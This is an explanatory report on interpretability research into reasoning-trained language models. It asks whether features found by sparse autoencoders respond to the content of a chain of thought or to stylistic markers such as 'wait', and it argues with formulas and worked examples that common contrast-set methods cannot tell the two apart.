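# Do the internal features of reasoning models track the content of a chain of thought or only its style?

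## What a feature is, and how the content of reasoning differs from its style

Large language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and a single instance of it a reasoning trace. Some recent models have been specially trained to write long traces. Researchers report features inside these models (directions in the numbers a model computes) that switch on while the model writes its trace. They disagree about whether the features respond to the reasoning itself or to the wording that usually comes with it, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "first, I need to".

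The answer matters to anyone who uses such a feature to study a model's reasoning. If a feature labelled "self-correction" actually responds to the word "wait", it will activate when a model writes "wait" but checks nothing, and it will miss errors the model corrects using only equations. An auditor who counted its activations would learn only how often the model wrote "wait", which anyone could count from the text.

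### Models trained to reason at length

A model can produce a chain of thought without special training, for instance when a user adds "Let's think step by step" to a question. Reasoning-trained models write long traces by default because developers trained them to, using reinforcement learning or imitation of another model's traces.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes both methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a first model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to a base model that had only learned to predict text. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for placing the trace and the answer between the right tags. Training then made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely. The reward did not depend on how the steps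 were worded. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The company therefore trained its main model, DeepSeek-R1, by first fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand traces in a conversational style, then running further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

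The imitation method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce traces that a larger one wrote. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with correct solutions. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, reports that a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning.

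Much of the research on reasoning features uses one of these six, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone can download it and run it on a single graphics card, and the original Llama model is available for comparison. It is small and old by 2026 standards. Its training is directly relevant to the dispute because it learned to predict both the calculations and the phrasing of another model's text, token by token, and never received a reward for a correct answer.

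### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden activation. In the distilled 8B model, the list has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds its output to the list it received and passes the sum on. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers take their input from it, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far.

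The activations of individual neurons are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a weighted combination of many neurons. Such a combination is a direction in the space of activations. In this report, a feature is such a direction whose strength researchers can read at every token.

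### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

To find the directions, researchers train a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on activations recorded from the language model. The SAE breaks each activation into a few components from a large learned dictionary, then tries to rebuild the activation from them.

The first half, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths:

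$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU sets every negative value to zero. The list $f$ is far longer than $x$. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used 65,536 features for the 4,096 numbers at layer 19 of the distilled Llama model. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength $f_i$ by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results:

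$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

With so many directions available, the network could rebuild the activation from thousands of small contributions that mean nothing to a human reader. Training therefore has to force most strengths to zero. Galichin and colleagues did this with an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength in use:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

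The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

The other common method is a Top-K rule, which keeps the K largest strengths at each token and sets the rest to zero. Suppose an activation consists of three perpendicular components with strengths 5, 3 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the best code under the L1 penalty is 4.5, 2.5 and 0, which shrinks the two strong components. A Top-K rule with K = 2 gives 5, 3 and 0. Both rules discard the weak component, even if it matters to what the model does next.

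In the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues trained, an average of 86 features were active per token, and together they explained 68.5% of the variance in the activations. The features did not capture the remaining 31.5%, so searching them could not find it.

This procedure produces a set of numbered directions without referring to reasoning or any other concept. People name the features afterwards by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which each feature is strongest, and looking for what these passages have in common. Galichin and colleagues inspected 200 shortlisted features this way, along with the next words that each feature made more likely, and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

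Some features are easier to name than others. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports one feature that responded most to tokens such as "matrix", "rows" and "theta", and interprets it as a feature of structured mathematics. Another responded to "think", "remember" and "must", but also to common function words, and the paper calls its interpretation of that feature only suggestive. Naming features from their top-activating passages is difficult in general. A passage in which a model reconsiders a step, for example, usually also contains the words people use when they reconsider, so such passages are equally good evidence that the feature tracks the reasoning or that it tracks the words.

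### One calculation in two styles

The content of a passage is the reasoning it carries out: its premises, operations, inferences and results, however worded. Style is the manner of wording. Take a small problem. A ticket costs 12 euros and children pay half; what do two adults and three children pay? A model might write:

> Okay, so I need to figure out the total here. Let me start with the adults. Two tickets at 12 euros, so that's 24, I think. Wait, the children pay half, so perhaps 6 each, and three of them would make 18. So altogether it should be 42 euros.

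Or it might write:

> Adults: 2 × 12 = 24. Child fare: 12 / 2 = 6. Children: 3 × 6 = 18. Total: 24 + 18 = 42.

Both versions have the same content because they start from the same fares, perform the same four operations and reach the same results. Almost everything else differs. For example, the hesitant version includes a "wait" that doesn't correct anything.

DeepSeek's training material contains pairs of reasoning traces and solutions that differ much more in style than in arithmetic. For example, in a prompt for generating answers to simple sums, the trace for 5 + 4 opens with "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4", and the solution that follows sets out the same addition in numbered steps.

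A style marker is a piece of wording that often accompanies reasoning but can occur without it. The markers in this research fall into five kinds.

| Kind of marker | Examples | Content it often accompanies |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | "perhaps", "maybe", "I think" | a guess that still needs a check |
| Transition words | "wait", "however", "alternatively", "therefore" | a correction, a new approach, a conclusion |
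| First-person planning phrases | "I need to figure out", "let's break down" | the division of a problem into parts |
| Formal register | "we are given", "the problem asks" | a statement of the premises |
| Notation and layout | equations, numbered steps, a boxed answer | a calculation or a final result |

The terse version of the ticket problem also has a style, marked by equations and labels. A feature that responded to it but not to the hesitant version might be detecting equals signs.

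### Why content and style are hard to pull apart

The difficulty comes from the third column of the table. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, stress that wording and reasoning are coupled rather than opposed, and that wording can be part of how a model expresses its reasoning.

"Wait" is the clearest case. Suppose the model had written "Five tickets at 12 euros make 60. Wait, the children pay half, so it is 24 plus 18, which is 42." Here the word marks a real correction, because the model drops the 60. The model could make the same correction without the word by writing "5 × 12 = 60. This ignores the child fare. 24 + 18 = 42." A detector of corrections would respond to both passages, but a detector of the word "wait" would miss the second and would also respond to the hesitant version, where nothing had gone wrong.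 In ordinary traces, the word and the correction often appear together, so the two detectors would be difficult to tell apart.

Real traces contain both uses of "wait". In one that DeepSeek published, about minimising a sum of square roots, the model writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", then goes back over its derivation in numbered steps and confirms the result. A few lines later it writes "Wait" again, but only to remark that 17² is 289, which the derivation had already used. DeepSeek's best-known example, which the company calls an "aha moment", is ambiguous. R1-Zero interrupts an algebra problem with several "wait"s and starts again, but the lines printed after the interruption begin by repeating the earlier algebra.

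The history of "wait" in training is also ambiguous. DeepSeek counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold while R1-Zero trained. "Wait" itself was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Training did not directly reward the word, so its spread suggests that it accompanied something that helped the model reach correct answers. But at about step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and accuracy and length both jumped. The word count alone cannot show whether "wait" contributed to the gain or just became more common in longer traces.

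DeepSeek introduced other markers deliberately. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek made this change because users found first-person traces more engaging. Human annotators rewrote traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the output. The company cautions that these vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". A distilled model therefore imitates some markers that emerged alongside successful problem-solving and others that DeepSeek chose to add, and the two kinds can't be distinguished from the text alone.

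The coupling may extend to the features themselves. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed three features that were highly active during the chain of thought. The model's formal output deteriorated along with its reasoning, and the paper concludes that the two do not run in independent modules. It also reports that blocking the main reasoning feature led the model to write more phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me think" while its calculation made no effective progress. If so, these stylistic markers can become more frequent even when the content of the reasoning gets worse.

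### Three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues make the dispute testable by defining a genuine reasoning feature as one that meets three conditions. The first is reasoning specificity, which means the feature responds reliably to text that involves reasoning and much less to other text. The second, which they call non-spurious correlation, is that the feature does not respond to non-reasoning text just because it contains associated phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider". The third is semantic invariance, which means the feature's response stays roughly the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in another tone, vocabulary or layout without changing the logic.

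For the ticket problem, a feature that meets all three conditions would respond about equally to the hesitant and terse versions, and would not respond to a note such as "Wait, perhaps I need to buy milk first". A feature for the word "wait" could do very well on the first condition, because the word is much more common in reasoning traces than in most other text, but the feature would fail the other two.

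Ma and colleagues call the definition intentionally strict. It is strict in that it tests features one at a time. They leave open that a single feature might respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning, and that a model might spread the relevant information over many features or hold it in a nonlinear form. A model could therefore track the content of its chain of thought closely even if every feature in the dictionary failed the test.

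## Studies that find features by comparing reasoning text with other text

A sparse autoencoder produces tens of thousands of unnamed features, too many to inspect one by one, so researchers need a rule for picking a few candidates. Most rules compare a collection of reasoning text with a collection of other text, together called a contrast set. Researchers keep the features that are much stronger on the reasoning text and then try to name them. Reasoning text differs from other text in wording as well as content, so a feature chosen this way meets at most the first of Ma and colleagues' three conditions.

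### Selecting features with a list of words

Galichin and colleagues noticed that reasoning-trained models often write the words people use when they think aloud, and hypothesised that these words mark the moments when the model is reasoning internally. If so, a feature that becomes active around these words is a candidate reasoning feature.

To compile a list, they compared reference solutions with DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same problems in OpenThoughts-114k, a public dataset of maths, science, coding and puzzle problems. They ranked words by how much more frequent they were in the traces and removed most words that are also common in books. They then chose the final list by hand, guided by linguistic research on how people talk through ideas. The list has ten items: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

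The traces and solutions answer the same problems, so a difference in topic cannot explain the word list. But the comparison removes anything the two share, including much of the calculation, and leaves vocabulary that appears in traces but that a finished solution doesn't need. The researchers also relied on judgement for some choices. For example, they kept "but" even though it exceeded their limit for common words, and they counted "but" and "another" only when capitalised, because the lower-case forms mostly occur outside reasoning.

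They then gave every feature a ReasonScore, computed over 10 million tokens of the same dataset:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i,D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j,D_R)}\,H_i^{\,\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu(i,D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j,D_{\neg R})}$$

The set $D_R$ contains each occurrence of the ten listed words, with the two tokens before it and the three after it, and $D_{\neg R}$ contains all other tokens. The average strength of feature $i$ over a set of tokens $D$ is $\mu(i,D)$. Dividing this average by its sum over all features gives the feature's share of the total activation in that set. Leaving $H_i$ aside, the score is the feature's share in $D_R$ minus its share in $D_{\neg R}$.

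Galichin and colleagues added the window because they expected a reasoning feature to be active as the model approaches and leaves a transition. In the hesitant version of the ticket problem, the window around "Wait" would cover roughly "think. Wait, the children" but not "pay half", the words that carry the new premise.

The factor $H_i$ is an entropy, which measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the list. If $p_i(r)$ is the portion of that activity that falls around word $r$, then

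$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\,\log p_i(r)$$

$H_i$ is 1 for a feature that is equally active around all ten items and 0 for a feature that is active around only one. The exponent $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.7, softens the penalty. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.20% of the activation near the listed words and 0.05% of the activation elsewhere. Its score then depends on how many of the words it responds to:

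| Active around | $H_i$ | $H_i^{0.7}$ | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten items equally | 1 | 1 | 0.150% |
| "wait" and "hmm" equally | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.036% |
| "wait" only | 0 | 0 | −0.050% |

The entropy penalty removes features that detect only a single word and favours those that are active around many of the listed words. These features may be active there because the words all mark a turn in the reasoning, or because most of them are hedges and connectives that often open a sentence.

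ReasonScore's selection rule also depends on wording. A feature that tracks corrections however the model words them would also be active on the version of the ticket problem that corrects the total without writing "wait". None of the ten items appears near that correction, so this activity would count towards the second term and lower the feature's score.

Galichin and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 0.3% of the 65,536 features, about 200. This cutoff is not a natural boundary, since the scores kept falling gradually beyond it, but 200 features are few enough to inspect by hand. They then kept a feature only if the relevant concept was reliably present whenever it was active, if it was active across varied reasoning tasks, and if it changed next-word probabilities in a way that fitted a reasoning process. The last condition makes the selection depend on wording a second time. Forty-six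 features met all three conditions, and the researchers link them to uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

Those labels depend partly on the labelling method. The researchers also amplified and suppressed each feature, showed the resulting text to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked it to describe what the feature did. They had labelled feature 61104 "uncertainty" from the passages on which it was active, but GPT-4o grouped it with features that add conceptual depth to explanations. They had labelled feature 25953 "exploration" by hand, but GPT-4o grouped it under "self-correction and backtracking". Five features were in a mixed group. Amplifying these made the text more formal and robotic, while suppressing them made it livelier and more conversational, which sounds much more like style than content.

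Galichin and colleagues anticipated the objection that the ten words on their list are superficial markers. When they stopped the model from writing any of these words in its traces, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning ten random words instead lowered the score to 48.6%, averaged over ten sets of words. On MATH-500, another set of competition problems, the score fell from 93.2% to 86.6% without the listed words and to 89.4% without random ones. The model's performance therefore depends on being able to write the listed words, possibly because a model that cannot write "wait" often fails to begin the check that would have followed. But the experiment did not test the features, and the scores would have dropped just as far if all 46 features only detected these words.

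The researchers also applied ReasonScore to an Nvidia Nemotron model and found features with similar activation patterns, which they take as evidence that reasoning features emerge across model families. However, the two models are not very independent, since both derive from Llama 3.1. The researchers rely mainly on steering experiments and a comparison with the original Llama model to support their claim that the features contribute to reasoning.

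Researchers can also use word lists to select features by their effect on what a model writes. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, object to contrast sets because it is hard to build pairs of texts that differ in only one reasoning strategy, and because a very active feature may have no useful effect on the model's output. They collected frequent words for each of five strategies, including backtracking and planning, and calculated which tokens each feature would make more likely. They kept a feature if at least two of its ten most strongly promoted tokens were keywords for a strategy. This left several tens of candidates out of 65,536 features. A language model then judged whether adding each candidate made the text show the strategy more explicitly.

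This procedure suits the researchers' aim of controlling the model, and their chosen features did so more effectively than directly raising the keywords' probabilities. It has the same limitation as ReasonScore when used to find features that track content. The first stage would exclude a feature that tracked backtracking but promoted none of the keywords.

### Ranking features by the difference between two collections

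Ma and colleagues used the more common kind of contrast, which needs no word list. They wanted to find candidate features like those in earlier studies and then try to refute them.

Their reasoning text came from two datasets. The s1K-1.1 dataset contains 1,000 difficult maths problems with detailed traces, and General Inquiry Thinking Chain-of-Thought contains 6,000 questions and answers from many subjects, with the reasoning written out. Their non-reasoning text came from the Pile, a large collection of general text, mostly from the web. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut them to 64 tokens, or about 50 words. An excerpt of that length can fit a plan and a short calculation, but it will rarely contain both an error and its later correction.

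For each passage, they recorded a feature's highest strength at any token. They chose the maximum so that long passages and repeated words would not inflate the result. It also means that a feature active on one word of a passage can score as highly as a feature active throughout. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

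$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(n_1-1)\,s_1^2 + (n_0-1)\,s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}$$

Subscript 1 refers to the reasoning text and subscript 0 to the Pile. For each collection, $m$ is the mean of the recorded maxima and $n$ is the number of passages. The standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_0$, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation.

Suppose a feature has strength 10 on every passage that contains "wait" and 0 on all others. If the word occurs in 40% of the reasoning passages and 5% of the Pile passages, the means are 4 and 0.5, and the standard deviations are about 4.90 and 2.18. With equal numbers of passages, the pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{(24 + 4.75)/2} \approx 3.79$, so Cohen's $d$ is $3.5/3.79 \approx 0.92$. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect, so a feature can reach that threshold even if it responds to only one word and is inactive on 60% of the reasoning passages.

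Ma and colleagues required each feature to have a d of at least 0.3, to be statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested, and to separate the two groups of passages to a minimum standard. They kept the 100 highest-ranked features in each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset). The table gives the mean d of these features in the main experiments, which covered two of Google's open Gemma 3 models and the distilled Llama model. It also shows how many features were selected with both reasoning datasets.

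| Model | Layer | Mean d, s1K-1.1 | Mean d, General Inquiry | Features in both top 100s | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 0.775 | 0.947 | 27 | 0.156 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.835 | 0.924 | 32 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 | 0.805 | 0.995 | 12 | 0.064 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 0.909 | 0.984 | 11 | 0.058 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 0.892 | 1.043 | 16 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 0.888 | 1.010 | 13 | 0.070 |
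| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 0.675 | 0.781 | not reported | not reported |

The mean effect sizes range from 0.675 to 1.043, which is medium to large. Ma and colleagues conclude that features can reliably distinguish reasoning text from other text at a statistical level, and they treat each selected feature as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

With effects of this size, a feature's activation strengths on the two collections overlap a lot. In one configuration, the researchers ranked features by how often they activated more strongly on a random reasoning passage than on a random Pile passage. The top 100 did so in about 67% of pairs on average, and their mean d was 0.830. A typical candidate therefore distinguishes reasoning text from Pile text only modestly well.

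The distilled Llama model, which was trained on R1's traces, has the lowest values in the table. The original Llama-3.1-8B, without that training, reached 0.851 on s1K-1.1 and 1.015 on General Inquiry. The researchers used different layers and dictionaries for the two models, so these values can't be used to judge which model separates the texts better. But the original model's results show that a model can have such features without any training on R1's traces. All the models were reading passages from existing datasets, so the comparison measures how features respond to reasoning text in the input. The features may respond differently while a model works out its own answer.

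The last two columns of the table show that the two datasets selected mostly different features, with between 68 and 89 of the 100 features on each list missing from the other. This is harder to reconcile with the idea of general reasoning features, because the datasets should have selected many of the same features if those features tracked reasoning in general. Jaccard similarity is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 27 shared features give 27 / (100 + 100 − 27) = 0.156.

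The low overlap suggests that the selected features depend heavily on the dataset. The datasets differ in both subject matter and style. General Inquiry traces, for example, contain many first-person plans such as "First, I need to consider". Overlap would also be low if models used different features for mathematical derivations and everyday questions, and the Jaccard figures cannot rule that out. The method exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a feature ranked 95th on one dataset and 105th on the other counts as not shared.

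Still, the overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of 100 features from the same Gemma dictionary of 16,384 would share fewer than one on average. Some features therefore respond to something that the two reasoning datasets share and the Pile mostly lacks, which could be a kind of reasoning or a kind of phrasing.

### Moving from tokens to steps

Checking a result or abandoning an approach usually takes at least a sentence, so some researchers look for features of whole steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, argue that a single token explains little about reasoning because the same token can play different roles in different contexts. They applied their method, RISE, to a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. They collected its answers to 500 maths problems, split the answers into steps at a delimiter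 token, and recorded the model's activation at each delimiter, by which point it had processed the whole step. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on these activations alone.

Zhang and colleagues call the method unsupervised because training the dictionary required no contrast set or word list. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, a dictionary of this kind recovers the true directions that make up the activations. The theorem does not establish what those directions mean, so a true direction could represent either the phrase "let me check" or the act of checking.

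To label the features, the researchers asked GPT-5 to classify each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and noted which features were strongest on each class. This comparison has an advantage over one between maths traces and web text, because all the steps come from the same model answering the same kind of question. On a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, features for reflection and backtracking lay close together and apart from most of the rest. However, similar maps also separated features associated with short answers from those associated with long ones, so clusters can form around a superficial property such as length.

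The labels depend on wording. The instructions to GPT-5 defined reflection as a step that checks earlier reasoning and states "its own uncertainty", so an explicit hedge was part of the definition. Zhang and colleagues also classified the steps with a keyword list, which included "wait", "make sure" and "let me check" for reflection and "alternatively" and "another way" for backtracking. The keyword labels matched the language models' labels on more than 85% of steps.

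Zhang and colleagues present this agreement as evidence that the labels are reliable. It also means that a short list of phrases could replace GPT-5 for most steps. The steps where the phrase list and GPT-5 disagreed would be more informative, since some may contain a check without the usual phrase, or the phrase without a check. The researchers did not test their features separately on those steps or reword any steps. Their causal evidence comes from steering, which changed how often the model wrote steps that count as reflection or backtracking.

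The researchers selected one group of features without using these labels. They searched for directions that made the model more certain of its next token when added to the activations, and called them confidence vectors. Adding these vectors made the model begin fewer steps with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and more with numbers, which the researchers describe as a change in reasoning style. The search did not target any particular word, but it did optimise the certainty of the model's next-token predictions, so it is hard to say whether the vectors act on confidence in the reasoning or on how readily the model starts a sentence with a hedge.

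*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the autoencoder, which is meant to represent only what each reasoning step adds. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to represent everything in an activation, including information carried over from earlier text. In this version, a small language model compresses the earlier steps and the current one into a sparse list of feature strengths. A second language model, the decoder, is trained to reproduce the current step from this list and the earlier steps. Because the decoder is given the earlier steps, the list does not need to store a number that the current step copies from them. The training loss adds an L1 penalty to the error in reproducing the step, and the penalty's weight is adjusted automatically to keep the list sparse.

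Yang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of a step from its feature strengths. The table compares the best variant of their method with the best variant of a token-level autoencoder. The results are for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, unless marked otherwise.

| Property of the step | Naive baseline | Token-level autoencoder | Step-level autoencoder |
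|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (accuracy) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 80.6% |
| Correctness, MATH-500 (accuracy) | 70.7% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Logicality, MATH-500 (accuracy) | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% |
| Length (error, lower is better) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.0 |
| First token (perplexity, lower is better) | 61.0 | 61.6 | 2.7 |

Perplexity expresses a prediction's uncertainty as a rough number of equally likely options. With the step-level features, the probe's perplexity for the first token was below three. The largest gains are therefore in predicting length and the first token, which are both aspects of form.

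The design usefully separates new information from old, but it does not separate content from style. The decoder is trained to reproduce the exact tokens of a step, so the features have to carry the step's wording as well as its content. For example, "Three of them would make 18" and "3 × 6 = 18" express the same calculation, but the decoder needs different information to produce each one.

The results for correctness and logicality are more relevant to content. Yang and colleagues infer from them that language models have at least partial awareness of whether a step is correct before they produce it. The evidence that this awareness comes before the step is weak, because the encoder computed the features after reading the completed step. Incorrect steps may also be longer or open with different words. The features carry information about both length and opening words, so a probe could identify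 incorrect steps from these differences without detecting the error. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare correct and incorrect steps with matched wording, which they do not do in the experiments they describe (probes, feature labelling, steering and weighted voting over answers). They also built the autoencoders from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, small general-purpose models that were not trained on long traces, so the results are only indirect evidence about reasoning-trained models.

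## What such a comparison can and cannot identify

A contrast between reasoning traces and web text varies content and style together. To separate the two, let $C$ be 1 for a passage that contains reasoning and 0 for one that does not, and let $S$ be 1 for a passage that contains style markers and 0 for one that does not. This gives four kinds of passage, here with examples based on the ticket problem:

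| | Markers present ($S=1$) | Markers absent ($S=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning present ($C=1$) | "Two tickets at 12 euros, so that's 24, I think. Wait, the children pay half…" | "Adults: 2 × 12 = 24. Child fare: 12 / 2 = 6…" |
| Reasoning absent ($C=0$) | "Wait, perhaps I need to buy milk first." | "The museum opens at nine." |

The usual contrast set fills only two opposite cells, the top left with reasoning traces and the bottom right with web text. This is approximate, since some web pages argue a case and many contain a "perhaps". But the set does not systematically include terse reasoning or markers without reasoning.

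### The algebra of the missing cells

A feature has an average activation in each of the four cells, and four numbers are enough to describe any such pattern:

$$A(C,S) = b + \alpha C + \beta S + \gamma\,CS$$

The baseline $b$ is the activation on plain text without reasoning. Reasoning alone adds $\alpha$, and markers alone add $\beta$. The last number, $\gamma$, is an interaction, the extra activation when reasoning and markers occur together. Subtracting the web-text cell from the trace cell gives

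$$A(1,1) - A(0,0) = \alpha + \beta + \gamma$$

The comparison measures the sum of the effects of content and style, but it can't show how much each contributes. A larger dataset makes the estimate of that sum more precise, and Cohen's d rescales it, but neither separates the two effects.

Take three features, each with a baseline of 1 and a contrast of 4:

| Feature | $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ | Neither | Markers only | Reasoning only | Both | Contrast |
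|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure content | 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Pure style | 0, 4, 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Active only when both are present | 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The usual contrast set gives identical results for all three features. Text with markers only would identify the pure style feature, and text with reasoning only would identify the pure content feature, but each would leave the other two indistinguishable. A researcher therefore needs both missing cells to tell all three apart. Mixtures are also possible. A feature with $\alpha = \beta = 2$ also has a contrast of 4, and its activation would be 3 in each of the missing cells.

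A feature could plausibly need both a stylistic cue and the matching content to activate. For example, it might activate on "wait" only when the word introduces a real correction. Such a feature is sensitive to content, but it would not activate on the same correction in a trace made up of equations.

In terms of the formula, a genuine reasoning feature as Ma and colleagues define it is the pure content feature. Reasoning specificity requires a large $\alpha+\beta+\gamma$. Their second condition, that markers alone do not activate the feature, requires $\beta$ to be close to zero. Semantic invariance requires similar activation on the hesitant and terse versions of the same reasoning, so $\beta+\gamma$ must also be close to zero. Together, these conditions require $\alpha$ to be large and both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to be close to zero.

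Brain researchers faced the same problem with cognitive subtraction. In this method, they scan people during a task and during a control task that lacks one mental component, then attribute the difference in brain activity to that component. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) objects that this assumes the components do not interact, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero without checking. It recommends factorial designs, which fill every cell of the grid. In its object-naming example, retrieving an object's name does not by itself activate the inferotemporal region of the brain, but it strongly changes that region's response to recognising the object. In the notation above, name retrieval has a $\beta$ of zero and a substantial $\gamma$.

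The comparison between reasoning traces and web text does not meet the requirements of even simple subtraction. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on measuring brain activity with light, explains that the two tasks should have similar inputs and responses and differ only in the processing between them. A maths trace and a web page give a language model different inputs.

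### What different comparisons hold constant

Real text collections also differ in ways the grid leaves out, and each difference adds a term to the contrast. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a difference of means can encode topic, writing style or length, and that some imbalance may remain even after researchers balance the dataset. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) adds syntax, answer format and task framing. Both papers discuss steering directions, but the same arithmetic applies to features selected by a difference of means.

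Some comparisons control much more than others:

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What still varies | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces against web text | The model that reads them | Content, markers, topic, register, author | $\alpha+\beta+\gamma$, plus terms for topic and the rest |
| Words near markers against other words in the same trace | Problem, author, general register | Markers, position in the sentence, any reasoning specific to those points | Mainly $\beta+\gamma$ |
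| Thinking against no-thinking answers to the same problem | Problem, model | Length, layout, markers, amount of written reasoning | Unequal shares of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ |
| Paraphrases of the same reasoning | Premises, operations, results | Wording, and often length and layout | $\beta+\gamma$ |
| Markers added to text without reasoning | The original passage, with no reasoning | Markers, fluency | $\beta$ |

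ReasonScore makes its comparison within a single trace, which removes differences of topic and author. This also removes most of $\alpha$, because the words away from the markers are part of the reasoning too. A feature that was equally active throughout a calculation would show almost no difference. The design can find content only if some distinctive kind of reasoning happens at the markers, as Galichin and colleagues assumed.

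Comparing a model's answers with and without thinking seems like the natural way to isolate reasoning, because the same model solves the same problem twice. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* did this with a distilled DeepSeek model of 7 billion parameters. The model wrote its usual trace in one condition, and in the other the researchers kept the thinking section empty so the model went straight to its written solution.

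A written solution still contains calculations, so the no-thinking condition removes much of the style but only part of the content. The paper sorted the tokens that activated each condition's 20 most active features into categories. On easy problems, the category it labels "reasoning" made up 6.1% of these tokens with thinking and 2.9% without, while mathematical symbols made up 15.6% with thinking and 22.3% without. The paper describes this as a contrast between verbal deduction and symbolic manipulation. But it defined the "reasoning" category by words such as "therefore", "first" and "then", so the difference could equally come from two ways of writing out similar steps.

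The most active thinking feature, number 4416, is similarly ambiguous. The paper calls it a reasoning monitor. It responds strongly to "Wait, let's see" and to a passage that squares 8.97 and compares the result with a target. Its response to the calculation is some evidence that it doesn't simply detect "wait", but that passage is also conversational ("is about", "still less than"), so it belongs in the same cell of the grid. The paper also doesn't report how active feature 4416 is on no-thinking answers. The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each condition, so they compared two different sets of features, not the same feature in two conditions.

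A related problem is that models with a built-in switch between the two modes can still show signs of thinking when it is turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the AIME 2024 problems in thinking mode, and its answers averaged 11,394 tokens. In no-thinking mode it solved 24%, but its answers still averaged 4,062 tokens, and in one example the model left its thinking section empty and then wrote "wait" in the visible solution. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) also found that hybrid models' no-thinking answers are longer than those of an ordinary instruction-following model and contain some reflective words. It describes the mode as "a softened form of thinking".

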